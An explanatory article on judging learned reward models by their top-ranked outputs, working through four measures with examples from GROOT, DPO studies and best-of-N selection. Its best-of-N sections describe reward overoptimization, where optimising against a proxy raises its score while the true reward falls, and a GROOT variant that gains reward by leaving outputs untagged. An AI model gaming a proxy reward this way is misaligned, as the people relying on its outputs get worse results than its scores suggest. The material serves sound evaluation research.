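# Judging a learned reward model by its top-ranked outputs: top-1 reward, average reward, maximum reward and rank correlation against a black-box reward

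## The setting: a hidden reward, a learned model and a ranked list

A reward function assigns a number to an output, such as a piece of code, a protein sequence or an answer to a question, and a higher number means a better output by that function's standard. The true reward function is often slow, expensive or unavailable when it is needed, so engineers train a learned reward model to approximate it and then need to check how well it does so. In one common test, they take the k outputs that the model ranks highest for an input (k is often 5 or 10), look up their true rewards, and report the reward of the first output, the average and maximum rewards of the k outputs, and the Spearman correlation between the model's order and the order by true reward.

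### The black-box reward

A black-box reward returns only a number for each output, with no explanation and no gradient to show how changing the output, or the model behind it, would raise the reward. The term describes how training uses the function, not whether the function is secret. A program that counts correct labels in a text is a black box in this sense if the training procedure receives only the count, even if the program's author knows exactly how it works. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, point out that much of the useful feedback in molecular design comes from physics simulations, which are not differentiable.

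Scoring programs are the simplest example. In competitive programming, a judge runs a submitted solution against hidden tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) treats such a judge as a function that returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Other programs return a graded score, for instance by comparing an output with a human-written reference answer. Such a program may run in a millisecond, but it can't score outputs for the inputs that users send later, because reference answers exist only for the training and test data.

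A laboratory assay is one example of a black-box reward. In deep mutational scanning, biologists systematically mutate a protein and measure how well each variant performs some function. According to *ProtLingo* (2026), a paper on protein language models, the ProteinGym benchmark collects 217 such assays, covering about 2.4 million variants. Each measurement is the reward for one sequence, and measuring a new sequence requires a new experiment.

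With human judgement, the function is a person's opinion of an output. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, describe it as a "golden" reward function that is generally inaccessible, and they use another trained model in its place in their experiments. Human judgement also fits the definition less neatly than a program or an assay does, because raters often say only which of two responses they prefer instead of giving each a number. Such comparisons can establish the true order of a list, which is all that a rank correlation needs, but an average reward requires ratings on a scale.

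Researchers also call the black-box reward the gold, golden or ground-truth reward, or the oracle, and they call the learned reward model the proxy or surrogate.

### Why train a model on it

A learned model usually stands in for the true reward because the true reward is slow or expensive to evaluate. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) lists wet-lab synthesis, docking calculations and the full training of a neural network as evaluations that limit how fast a search can proceed. A learned model can score millions of candidates in the time one true evaluation takes.

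*Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) trained a policy, a model that generates outputs and learns to raise their reward, on a protein design task. Its designs reached a mean fitness of 1.07 with unlimited access to the true scoring function, but 0.41 with a fixed number of queries per round. This gap is a reason to want a plentiful source of reward, but it doesn't show how accurate a learned substitute has to be.

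Running a program can also be slow and expensive. *RM-RF* (2026) presents a model that reads source code and a newly generated unit test and predicts, without compiling or running them, whether the test would run, whether it would cover more of the code, and whether it would catch more deliberately planted bugs. The model is faster and cheaper than execution but makes many errors, with an average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) of 0.69.

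*SWE-RM* (2025), on agents that repair software, gives a reason to use a learned model that is unrelated to price. Unit tests give the same result for two attempts that both pass or both fail, but a learned model can still rank one above the other. This extra detail helps in training, where using the model raised the share of issues resolved on the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified by 3 percentage points over training with test execution alone. It makes evaluation harder, because when the black-box rewards are tied, they can't be used to check the learned model's ranking.

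### Two kinds of learned reward model

The phrase "learned reward model" can mean either a separate scorer or a generator. A scorer takes an input and an output and returns a predicted reward. A generator produces the outputs itself and has been trained so that its probabilities follow the reward. In both cases, the model score is the number used to rank the outputs.

A separate scorer for text usually starts life as a language model. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set it out, the network turns an input x and an output y into a vector h(x, y), and the score is the inner product of that vector with a trained vector u:

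s(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

If the black box has supplied numbers, training can fit the score to them by regression. If only comparisons are available, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ it is

−ln σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the preferred output leads by 2 points the loss is about 0.13, and when it trails by 2 points the loss is about 2.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A scorer that has learned from comparisons alone therefore gives an order, and its scores need not be in the units of the reward at all.

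A text generator already assigns a log-probability to every output. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with some probability, and the logarithms of those probabilities add up to the output's log-probability. Ordinary training raises this figure for reference outputs but does little to teach the generator how to order the alternatives. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) observe in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* that the resulting probabilities often fail to rank generated texts by quality.

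Their remedy is a further round of training on pairs of the model's own candidates. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the measured quality of the better and the worse candidate. One of the losses they tested is

max(0, β(q⁺ − q⁻) − log p(y⁺|x) + log p(y⁻|x))

which falls to zero once the better candidate leads in log-probability by a margin proportional to the gap in quality. With β = 0.5 and qualities of 5 and 1, the required margin is 2, so the loss keeps pushing until the better candidate is about 7.4 times as probable as the worse one. Zhao and colleagues measured quality by similarity to a reference text. The reward can equally come from a black box, or from a laboratory: *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* describes a protein generator that learned from measured stability in place of human preferences.

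One complication is that some methods do not use the plain log-probability. Razin and colleagues study the implicit reward, which compares the trained generator π with a reference model π_ref, normally the same model before training:

s(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Log-probability and implicit reward can rank the same outputs differently. Suppose training raises output A's log-probability from −14 to −10 and output B's from −9 to −8. B ranks first by log-probability after training, but A ranks first by implicit reward because its log-probability rose by 4, compared with 1 for B. Anyone reporting a test on a ranked list therefore has to state which score they used to rank the outputs.

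Separate scorers and generators also differ in how well their rankings hold up on unfamiliar outputs. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The generators' implicit rewards were less robust on paraphrased or translated responses, but performed comparably or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers' explanation for the lower robustness is that a generator's score depends heavily on the particular tokens in a response, so training that raises the score of one response may not change the score of a paraphrase, or may even lower it.

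### Where the ranked list comes from

A top-k list contains the k outputs with the highest model scores for one input. There are two common ways to produce the list, and they differ in which outputs are available to rank.

In the first, the evaluator fixes a candidate pool for each input in advance, and every model under test ranks the same pool. In ProteinGym, for example, all models score the same measured variants. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) uses the same setup for causal reasoning problems, with eight stored candidate answers per problem from which every method picks one. A learned reward model picked a correct answer 30.5% of the time, the generator's own confidence 30.1%, and a language model acting as judge 27.4%. Only 51.8% of the pools contained a correct answer, which capped every method at the same level, so the differences between the methods come from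 ranking alone. *Poolwise* (2026) also uses shared pools to test reward models for text, and all six of its core models score every candidate.

The pool may come from a generator. In best-of-N selection, for example, a program samples N outputs and returns the one with the highest model score. The pool is fixed because all the reward models being compared score the same samples.

In the other arrangement each generator fills its own list, usually by beam search. Beam search builds outputs token by token: at every step it extends each of the k partial outputs it is holding by every possible next token, and keeps the k most probable results. It is an approximation, because it can drop a beginning that would have led to a more probable whole, and so the finished list need not contain the k most probable outputs. (*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works through a small case, and *Best-First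 Beam Search* (2020) describes the method as a pruned breadth-first search.)

When two generators each search for their own outputs, they are evaluated on different lists, so a high average reward may mean that a generator ranks outputs well or only that it produces better ones. The same applies to other generation methods. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) compares design methods by the maximum fitness and the top-100 mean fitness of the sequences each method found. This is sensible when the aim is to find good proteins, but it does not measure ranking ability separately.

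Another experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a model can rank outputs well without being able to generate correct ones. The task concerned Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given one valid and one invalid route, a generator's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test cases, compared with 98.0% for a separate scorer. Yet the generator could not produce a single valid route. It would look excellent if tested on a fixed pool of routes, but a list from its own search would probably contain no valid ones.

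The two arrangements also require different numbers of black-box evaluations. For 1,000 inputs, a fixed pool of 50 candidates per input requires 50,000 rewards, which can be reused to test any number of models. If each model's own search instead produces a list of five candidates per input, each model requires at most 5,000 new rewards. If the lists don't overlap, both arrangements require the same number of rewards at ten models.

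### Notation and the four measures

The input is x, and the model gives an output y the score s(x, y). The top-k list y₁, y₂, …, yₖ is sorted by model score, so s(x, y₁) ≥ s(x, y₂) ≥ … ≥ s(x, yₖ). The black-box reward of yᵢ is R(x, yᵢ), or Rᵢ for short. For the correlation, dᵢ is the difference between yᵢ's place in the model's order and its place when the same k outputs are sorted by reward, highest first. In *GROOT*, Hashimoto and Raman (2022) report all four measures side by side for generators that label text.

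| Measure | Formula | Range | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 reward | R₁ | that of R | How good is the output the model puts first? |
| Average reward | (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k | that of R | How good is the list as a whole? |
| Maximum reward | max(R₁, …, Rₖ) | that of R | How good is the best output in the list? |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1)) | −1 to 1 | Does the model's order match the order by reward? |

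The correlation formula holds when no two rewards in the list are equal. The model score determines which outputs enter the list and in what order, but its value does not appear in any of the four formulas.

Suppose a list of five outputs has rewards 3, 5, 1, 2 and −1 in model order. The top-1 reward is 3, the average is 10/5 = 2 and the maximum is 5. The five outputs rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 by reward. Four of them are one place away from their place in the model's order, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

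These are the results for a single input. An evaluator computes each measure for every input and then averages over inputs, so that each input counts equally. This is a routine step for the three reward measures, but it matters a great deal for the correlation. For example, suppose there are two inputs with two outputs each. On the hard input the rewards are 1 and 2 and the model's scores are 0.2 and 0.1. On the easy input the rewards are 8 and 9 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The model ranks both pairs backwards, so the mean of the two correlations is −1. If all four outputs are ranked together, the correlation is 0.6, because the model scores the easy input's outputs higher than the hard input's.

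Protein benchmarks use the same rule, with assays in place of inputs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, takes the unweighted mean of the per-assay correlations, including the negative ones. Each of those correlations covers all the scored variants in an assay, whereas the correlation in the table covers only the k outputs that the model ranked highest.

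## A study that reports all four measures, and an example where they disagree

In 2022, Hashimoto and Raman of Google published GROOT, a method for training a text generator on a black-box reward, and tested it with all four measures. Their reward is simple enough to calculate by hand, so readers can check the measures on outputs printed in the paper. The measures disagree on one of those examples and in several of the dataset averages.

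### The task and its reward

The task is sequence labelling, in which the generator copies a text and adds tags around the parts that matter to some application. Given the shop query "black & decker blender under 100", it should tag "black & decker" as a brand, "blender" as a product and "under 100" as a price. Some errors do more harm than others. If the generator tags "black" as a colour, the shop may show the customer only black blenders. If it leaves the brand untagged, the search only loses a filter.

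The reward reflects this difference. Let TP be the number of predicted tags that match the human annotation, and FP the number that don't. Then

precision′ = (TP − 2 × FP) / (TP + FP)

R = 4 × precision′ + recall

where recall is the share of the annotator's tags that the generator found. Ordinary precision, TP / (TP + FP), never falls below 0, and Hashimoto and Raman point out that it treats an output full of wrong tags like an output with no tags at all. Their modified precision is −2 for the wrong tags and 0 for the empty output. R therefore runs from −8, when every tag is wrong, to 5 for a perfect output, and an output without tags earns 0.

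This formula penalizes wrong guesses heavily. Suppose a text has three parts to tag and the generator has tagged two correctly. Leaving the third part untagged gives a reward of 4.67. A correct third tag raises that to 5, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.67. A guess therefore raises the reward on average only if it has more than about a 92% chance of being right.

### How GROOT trains the generator

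The generator is mT5, a pretrained multilingual language model. Hashimoto and Raman first trained it in the usual way, to give the human annotation a high probability, and they use the resulting model as their baseline. In its top-5 lists, especially for texts it has trained on, the annotated answer has nearly all the probability and the other four outputs are mostly poor.

That is a problem for an earlier translation method, described by Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*. Their stated goal is to maximize top-1 reward, the reward of the most probable candidate. They could not differentiate this reward, so they trained on the order of candidates instead. For each input, they took ten candidates from beam search and trained the generator to put a margin between the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. They reasoned that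 a small training step leaves the set of candidates unchanged, so top-1 reward can rise only if a better candidate moves up the list. Both the top-1 reward and the average reward of the ten candidates rose during training.

Hashimoto and Raman object that such a method gains little from a list of poor candidates. GROOT therefore adds improved outputs that the generator might not have found by itself. For each training text, it runs beam search for five outputs, computes their rewards and picks the best one that is not already perfect. A correction function then compares this output with the human annotation. It replaces wrong tags where the tagged words are right, and drops the wrong tags it cannot repair that way. If the result would be identical to the annotation, the function returns to the original output and only drops the wrong tags.

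Training then contrasts the corrected output with the original, using the margin loss that Zhao and colleagues applied to pairs of a generator's own candidates. Here the black-box reward measures quality and β = 0.5, so the loss pushes the corrected output's log-probability above the original's by at least half the difference in their rewards. Another term of the same form contrasts the annotation with the corrected output, and the ordinary training loss is added with a weight of 0.1. Hashimoto and Raman repeat the cycle, each time starting from the latest generator's lists.

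The correction function uses the human annotation, which a black box doesn't provide, so it can't be applied directly to, say, a protein assay, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Hashimoto and Raman allow for correction functions that are trained models, but their experiments use the annotation.

Zhao and colleagues, who call their method sequence likelihood calibration, compared four losses and found that the simplest did best. It requires only that the better of two candidates lead by a fixed margin, however large the gap in quality. It improved their overall score by 4.3%, against 3.6% for the loss with a margin proportional to the gap. They also found a practical sign that the order had improved. After calibration, the quality of the most probable output kept rising as they searched through more candidates, whereas before calibration it eventually fell.

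### One sentence, before and after

Hashimoto and Raman print the five outputs for the request "book seven in neighboring moorpark", from the validation data of SNIPS, a set of commands to a voice assistant. The correct tags are a party size for "seven", a spatial relation for "neighboring" and a city for "moorpark". All the outputs get "seven" right, and all but one get "neighboring" right, so they differ mainly on "moorpark". The paper prints no rewards for these lists, so the rewards and measures below come from applying its formula by hand.

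| Place | Baseline: "moorpark" is | Reward | GROOT: "moorpark" is | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a geographic point of interest | 0.667 | untagged | 4.667 |
| 2 | a point of interest | 0.667 | a geographic point of interest | 0.667 |
| 3 | a city (correct) | 5 | a point of interest | 0.667 |
| 4 | an object name | 0.667 | a city (correct) | 5 |
| 5 | part of the tag on "neighboring" | −1.667 | an object name | 0.667 |

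The baseline's first output has two correct tags and one wrong one. Its modified precision is (2 − 2)/3 = 0 and its recall is 2/3, so its reward is 0.667. In the baseline's fifth output, a single tag covers "neighboring moorpark", so one tag is right and one is wrong. The modified precision is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, the recall is 1/3, and the reward is −2 + 0.333 = −1.667. GROOT's first output has two correct tags and no wrong ones, so its reward is 4 + 0.667 = 4.667.

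| Measure | Baseline | GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 reward | 0.667 | 4.667 |
| Average reward | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Maximum reward | 5 | 5 |
| Spearman rank correlation (tied outputs share their average rank) | 0.45 | 0.11 |

After training, the top-1 and average rewards rise, the maximum stays the same, and the correlation falls by three quarters. The four outputs that appear in both lists keep the same order, and the correlation among them is −0.26 both before and after training. The fall in overall correlation, taken alone, would suggest that GROOT had damaged the generator's ordering.

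The correlation fell because the list changed. The baseline's list included one very bad output, correctly ranked last, and this alone raised the correlation from −0.26 to 0.45. GROOT's list doesn't include that output and has a new, good one in first place. The new output also raises the correlation, but by less, because it is only the second best and the best one now ranks fourth.

The training loss may explain why the new output moved to the top, because it discourages doubtful tags much more strongly than it encourages correct ones. Suppose a training text poses the same problem and its baseline output mislabels a city. Replacing the wrong tag would produce the annotation, so the correction function drops the tag instead. The reward gap between the untagged and mislabelled versions is 4, so the required margin is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the untagged version has to become about 7.4 times as probable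 as the mislabelled one. The gap between the annotation and the untagged version is only 0.333, so the required margin is 0.17, and the correct tag has to be only about 1.2 times as probable as no tag.

Based on Shu and colleagues' reasoning, we would have expected GROOT to move the correct answer up from third place. That would have raised the top-1 reward to 5 without any new outputs. Instead, GROOT raised it to 4.667 with an output that the baseline's beam search had not returned.

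### Results on whole datasets

Hashimoto and Raman trained each kind of model five times and computed every measure on lists of five outputs. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five runs for SNIPS, ATIS (requests about flights) and MIT-R (questions about restaurants). Shu++ is their name for the method of Shu and colleagues applied to tagging. GROOT-NG ("no gold") omits the loss term that contrasts the annotation with the corrected output, but it still uses the annotation in the correction function and the ordinary training loss.

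| Dataset | Measure | Baseline | Shu++ | GROOT | GROOT-NG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | Top-1 reward | 4.066 ± 0.185 | 4.058 ± 0.052 | 4.231 ± 0.074 | 4.215 ± 0.029 |
| | Average reward | −0.015 ± 0.146 | 0.679 ± 0.058 | 2.089 ± 0.124 | 2.159 ± 0.144 |
| | Maximum reward | 4.831 ± 0.054 | 4.720 ± 0.043 | 4.922 ± 0.013 | 4.911 ± 0.010 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.714 ± 0.010 | 0.659 ± 0.049 | 0.837 ± 0.023 | 0.826 ± 0.019 |
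| ATIS | Top-1 reward | 4.257 ± 0.030 | 4.038 ± 0.130 | 4.333 ± 0.028 | 4.300 ± 0.033 |
| | Average reward | 0.746 ± 0.115 | 0.105 ± 1.876 | 2.737 ± 0.290 | 2.797 ± 0.114 |
| | Maximum reward | 4.630 ± 0.032 | 4.375 ± 0.184 | 4.792 ± 0.021 | 4.759 ± 0.029 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.677 ± 0.008 | 0.688 ± 0.005 | 0.800 ± 0.092 | 0.759 ± 0.073 |
| MIT-R | Top-1 reward | 2.467 ± 0.131 | 2.614 ± 0.011 | 2.852 ± 0.074 | 3.190 ± 0.020 |
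| | Average reward | −0.523 ± 0.110 | 0.502 ± 0.145 | 0.659 ± 0.106 | 0.838 ± 0.020 |
| | Maximum reward | 4.297 ± 0.076 | 4.057 ± 0.016 | 4.607 ± 0.051 | 4.679 ± 0.011 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.629 ± 0.007 | 0.651 ± 0.011 | 0.656 ± 0.004 | 0.658 ± 0.007 |

On SNIPS, GROOT improves all four measures, but by very different amounts. The top-1 reward rises by 0.165, which is less than the baseline's standard deviation between runs, so chance could account for much of it. The average reward rises by 2.1, far more than the spread between runs. This average covers five outputs, including the top-ranked one, so we can calculate the mean reward of the other four, which is −1.04 for the baseline and 1.55 for GROOT. Most of the improvement on SNIPS is therefore in these four outputs, which an application that uses only the top-ranked output would never show.

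The results for Shu++ are more mixed. On ATIS, its correlation is slightly higher than the baseline's (0.688 against 0.677), but its top-1, average and maximum rewards are lower. Choosing between the two models by correlation would therefore favor Shu++, even though its top-1 reward is 0.22 lower. The difference in average reward on ATIS means little, because the standard deviation for Shu++ is 1.876. On SNIPS, Shu++ has an average reward 0.69 higher than the baseline's and almost the same top-1 reward, but its maximum reward and correlation are lower.

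The measures also disagree when the baseline gets larger. Hashimoto and Raman repeated the experiment with the largest version of mT5, which has about 13 billion parameters. On SNIPS, its baseline has a higher top-1 reward than the smaller model's (4.398 against 4.066) but a lower correlation (0.629 against 0.714). The same happens on ATIS and on the English part of MTOP, another set of commands to an assistant.

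In the main results GROOT beats Shu++ on every measure, but in the appendix Shu++ leads on some. With a reward based on Jaccard similarity (the overlap between two sets divided by their union), Shu++ has an average reward of 0.329 ± 0.033 on MTOP, and GROOT has 0.200 ± 0.005. Shu++ is also slightly ahead on top-1 reward, 0.845 to 0.837, but GROOT has a much higher correlation, 0.811 to 0.708. With a reward based on the Tversky index, which is related to Jaccard similarity, Shu++ again leads on average reward, 0.249 to 0.140, and GROOT leads on the other three measures. Shu++ also has the higher average reward on a news dataset, but the runs vary too much for that difference to be meaningful.

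Hashimoto and Raman do not state how they rank outputs with equal rewards when they compute the correlation, although ties must be common when a text has only two or three tags. The baseline's list for "moorpark" has a correlation of 0.45 if tied outputs share their average rank, 0.7 if every tie goes in the model's favour and 0.1 if every tie goes against it. They also don't state what they do when all five rewards are equal, which leaves the correlation undefined. They label the scores that order the lists as negative log-likelihoods, but if these were plain log-probabilities, the baseline's first two outputs for "moorpark" would have probabilities of 0.81 and 0.57, which add up to more than 1. The most likely reason is that the scores were adjusted for the length of the output.

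For each model, the researchers saved checkpoints at regular intervals during training and tested the one with the highest top-1 reward on the validation data. Shu and colleagues had chosen theirs in the same way. This is reasonable if the application uses only the first output, but it means that the other three measures describe models chosen for their top-1 reward. Choosing checkpoints by average reward or correlation might have led to a different ranking of the methods.

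### A higher reward with fewer exact matches

On MIT-R, GROOT-NG has the best result in the table on all four measures, and it raises the top-1 reward from 2.467 to 3.190. But the share of first outputs that exactly match the human annotation falls from 0.623 ± 0.015 to 0.447 ± 0.033. With the full version of GROOT, that share falls only to 0.583.

The drop comes from missing tags. Recall falls from 0.814 to 0.658, while ordinary precision hardly changes, from 0.803 to 0.809. Modified precision still rises from 0.413 to 0.633 because GROOT-NG sometimes outputs no tags. For any output with at least one tag, modified precision equals three times ordinary precision minus 2. If every GROOT-NG output had a tag, the average would be 3 × 0.809 − 2 = 0.427. An empty output scores 0 on both measures, where the formula would give −2, so each percentage point of empty outputs adds 0.02 to the average.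 The remaining difference of 0.206 implies that GROOT-NG leaves about one sentence in ten untagged. The same calculation for the baseline gives about one in 500.

Hashimoto and Raman acknowledge the loss of exact matches and attribute it to the variant's stronger focus on its training reward. The four measures are correct here, because under this reward a cautious output is worth more than a mistaken one. But all four depend on the outputs only through the reward, so none of them could have revealed the loss.

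A fall in another metric isn't always a bad sign. Shu and colleagues trained their translation models on BLEURT, a learned metric that imitates human ratings. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10% in every language pair, while scores on BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell. Human judges found that the new translations conveyed the meaning of the source more fully, which was a reason to trust BLEURT over BLEU. Hashimoto and Raman report no comparable check by people who use the tagged text.

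### Whether probability follows reward in other generators

The correlations in the table, from 0.63 to 0.84, are high for a text generator, partly because a tagged text has one right answer and the baseline often puts it first. If the first output earns 5 and the other four all earn the same lower reward, the correlation is 0.71 with tied ranks averaged, even though the model hasn't shown that it can order those four. The baseline's correlations on SNIPS and ATIS are close to 0.71.

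The correlation can be much lower for summaries, which have no single right answer. *BRIO* (2022), a paper on training summarisers to order their own candidates, reports the mean Spearman correlation between a generator's probabilities and the candidates' similarity to a reference summary. With 16 candidates per article, the correlation was 0.047 for BART, a standard summariser, and 0.184 after training on the order of candidates. On candidates written by another model, it rose from 0.121 to 0.277. Both summarisers scored the same candidates in this second comparison, so it shows an improvement in ordering, which GROOT's results on separate lists cannot show by themselves.

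Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) sampled 32 responses to each prompt and correlated their log-probabilities with whether they were correct. The correlations for single prompts were spread evenly around zero on five of six benchmarks, and their mean was positive only on a set of mathematics problems. Across different prompts in the same dataset, however, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. High probability can therefore indicate that a question is easy without identifying its best answer.

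Training a model on human preferences between pairs of responses may not remedy this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%, and most of the models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four well-known chat models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

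Their explanation concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a generator through its implicit reward, the change in log-probability relative to a reference model. The loss can fall while the generator still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the preferred one by c. Chen and colleagues prove that the generator ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below −ln σ(βc), where β is a DPO setting. The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.13 when c = 20 and to 0.007 when c = 50. In a training run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. GROOT's loss doesn't use a reference model, and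 it reaches zero only when the plain log-probabilities are in the right order by the required margin.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example in which DPO makes the order worse. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, so raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second. The training data consist mostly of comparisons between the first and third responses. To fit those comparisons, DPO raises the probability of the first response. The three probabilities become 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which makes the best response the least likely. The expected reward is 0.895, lower than the 1 expected from picking a response at random. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO puts the best response first and the expected reward is 1.17. A real language model has far more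 adjustable parameters, so the example proves only that such a reversal can happen, and that it can depend on which pairs the data contain.

Later methods do somewhat better. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) adjusts the margin for each pair according to how well the model already ranks it. In tests of four models on pairs whose preferred response has better content but worse style, DPO ranked 13% to 19% of the pairs correctly and AMaPO 16% to 25%. Both methods scored between 85% and 92% when the preferred response also had the better style, which suggests that the models' probabilities still follow style far more than content.

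Better ranking does not guarantee better outputs either. Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's own response to a baseline's. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy on the stored pairs kept rising while the win rate fell.

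## Top-1 reward: the value of the output the model would choose

The top-1 reward, R₁, is the right measure when an application uses only the output that the model ranks first, such as when a shop runs one tagged query, an assistant sends one reply, or a laboratory can afford to test only one protein. If several outputs share the highest score, the evaluator should average their rewards, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which a file lists them.

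### Separating the choice from the pool

Top-1 reward can be high because the model chose well or because almost every candidate in the pool has a high reward. For example, one input might have six candidates, listed from the highest model score to the lowest.

| Place by model score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box reward | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The top-1 reward is 5, the pool mean is 4 and the best candidate has a reward of 8. If a stronger generator had produced the pool and every reward were 3 points higher, the top-1 reward would be 8, although the model's ranking would be the same. A random choice from a pool with a mean of 6 would, on average, also beat the original top-1 reward of 5.

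The normalised top-1 reward removes the effect of the pool:

(R₁ − pool mean) / (pool maximum − pool mean)

The numerator is the gain over a random choice, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. The pool maximum covers every candidate, not just a top-k list. In the example, the result is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25, and adding 3 to every reward doesn't change it.

A perfect choice gives 1, a random choice gives 0 on average, and a choice below the pool mean gives a negative number, with no fixed lower limit. If five candidates are worth 10 and the sixth is worth 0, the mean is 8.33, so picking the sixth gives −8.33/1.67 = −5. A few such pools can dominate an average over inputs. One way to prevent this is to divide the total gain over all inputs by the total of the largest possible gains. Wen and colleagues use a ratio of this kind, the normalised drop ratio, to compare whole policies.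 They divide the expected gain from optimising against a learned model by the expected gain from optimising in the same way against the golden reward.

The denominator is zero when all the candidates have the same reward. Every choice is then equally good, so the input provides no evidence about the model's ability to choose, and scoring it as 0 or 1 would penalise or reward the model for nothing. It is sensible to leave the input out of the normalised average, keep it in the plain top-1 average, and report how many inputs this affected. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did much the same with its pools of correct and incorrect answers. It discarded every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong, and in most cases also those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right. Summing the numerators and denominators separately over all inputs before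 dividing needs no such rule unless every pool is tied.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses ranks instead. It sorts a prompt's 960 stored rewards from lowest to highest and divides the chosen response's rank by 961, with tied rewards sharing their average rank. In the six-candidate pool, a reward of 5 is fourth from the bottom, which gives 4/7 = 0.57. This version never divides by zero. If there are no ties, the best of N randomly drawn responses has an average normalised rank of exactly N/(N + 1), which is a convenient reference point. However, ranks ignore the size of the differences, so the second-best response gets the same score whether its reward is 0.01 or 100 points below the best.

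### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection samples N outputs and returns the one that the learned reward model scores highest. The black-box reward of that output is the top-1 reward for a pool of N outputs. Each top-1 result applies to a particular pool size, so a report that omits N is incomplete.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes best-of-N as a natural way to test a learned metric because it shows the effect of optimising against that metric. As N increased, in tests up to 2,048, summaries chosen by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, appeared to get worse much sooner than those chosen by learned reward models.

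Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in detail. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the black box, and they trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. As N grew, the black-box reward of the chosen output first rose and later fell. They found that the gain over the generator's average output follows

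gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

and α and β are constants fitted for each learned model. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from the generator's usual ones. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

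How far the reward rises before it falls depends partly on how much data the learned model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a black box with 70 billion parameters and values of N up to 8,192. The highest reward at any N grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Increasing that number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this square root by only 40%. For the smallest learned model, the plain logarithm fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and both fit far better than growth in proportion to the data.

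### Expected top-1 reward as an average over score quantiles

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why the reward can rise and then fall. They start from an identity they credit to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

An output's score quantile u is the share of outputs the generator would produce for the same input that have a lower model score, so an output at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the mean black-box reward of the outputs at quantile u, and suppose no two outputs have the same score.

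Now draw N outputs independently. Whatever the scale of the scores, each draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between quantiles 0 and 1. A draw at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 draws all fall below it. Each of them does so with probability u, so all of them do with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has the density N u^(N−1). The mean reward of a winner at quantile u is Q(u), and averaging over all the places where the winner can fall gives the expected top-1 reward:

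V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

For N = 1, the weight is 1 everywhere, and V(1) is the mean reward of the generator's outputs. If reward rises linearly with the score quantile, so that Q(u) = u, the integral is N/(N + 1), the same as the average rank above.

As N grows, the weight moves towards the highest scores. The share of the weight above quantile q is 1 − q^N.

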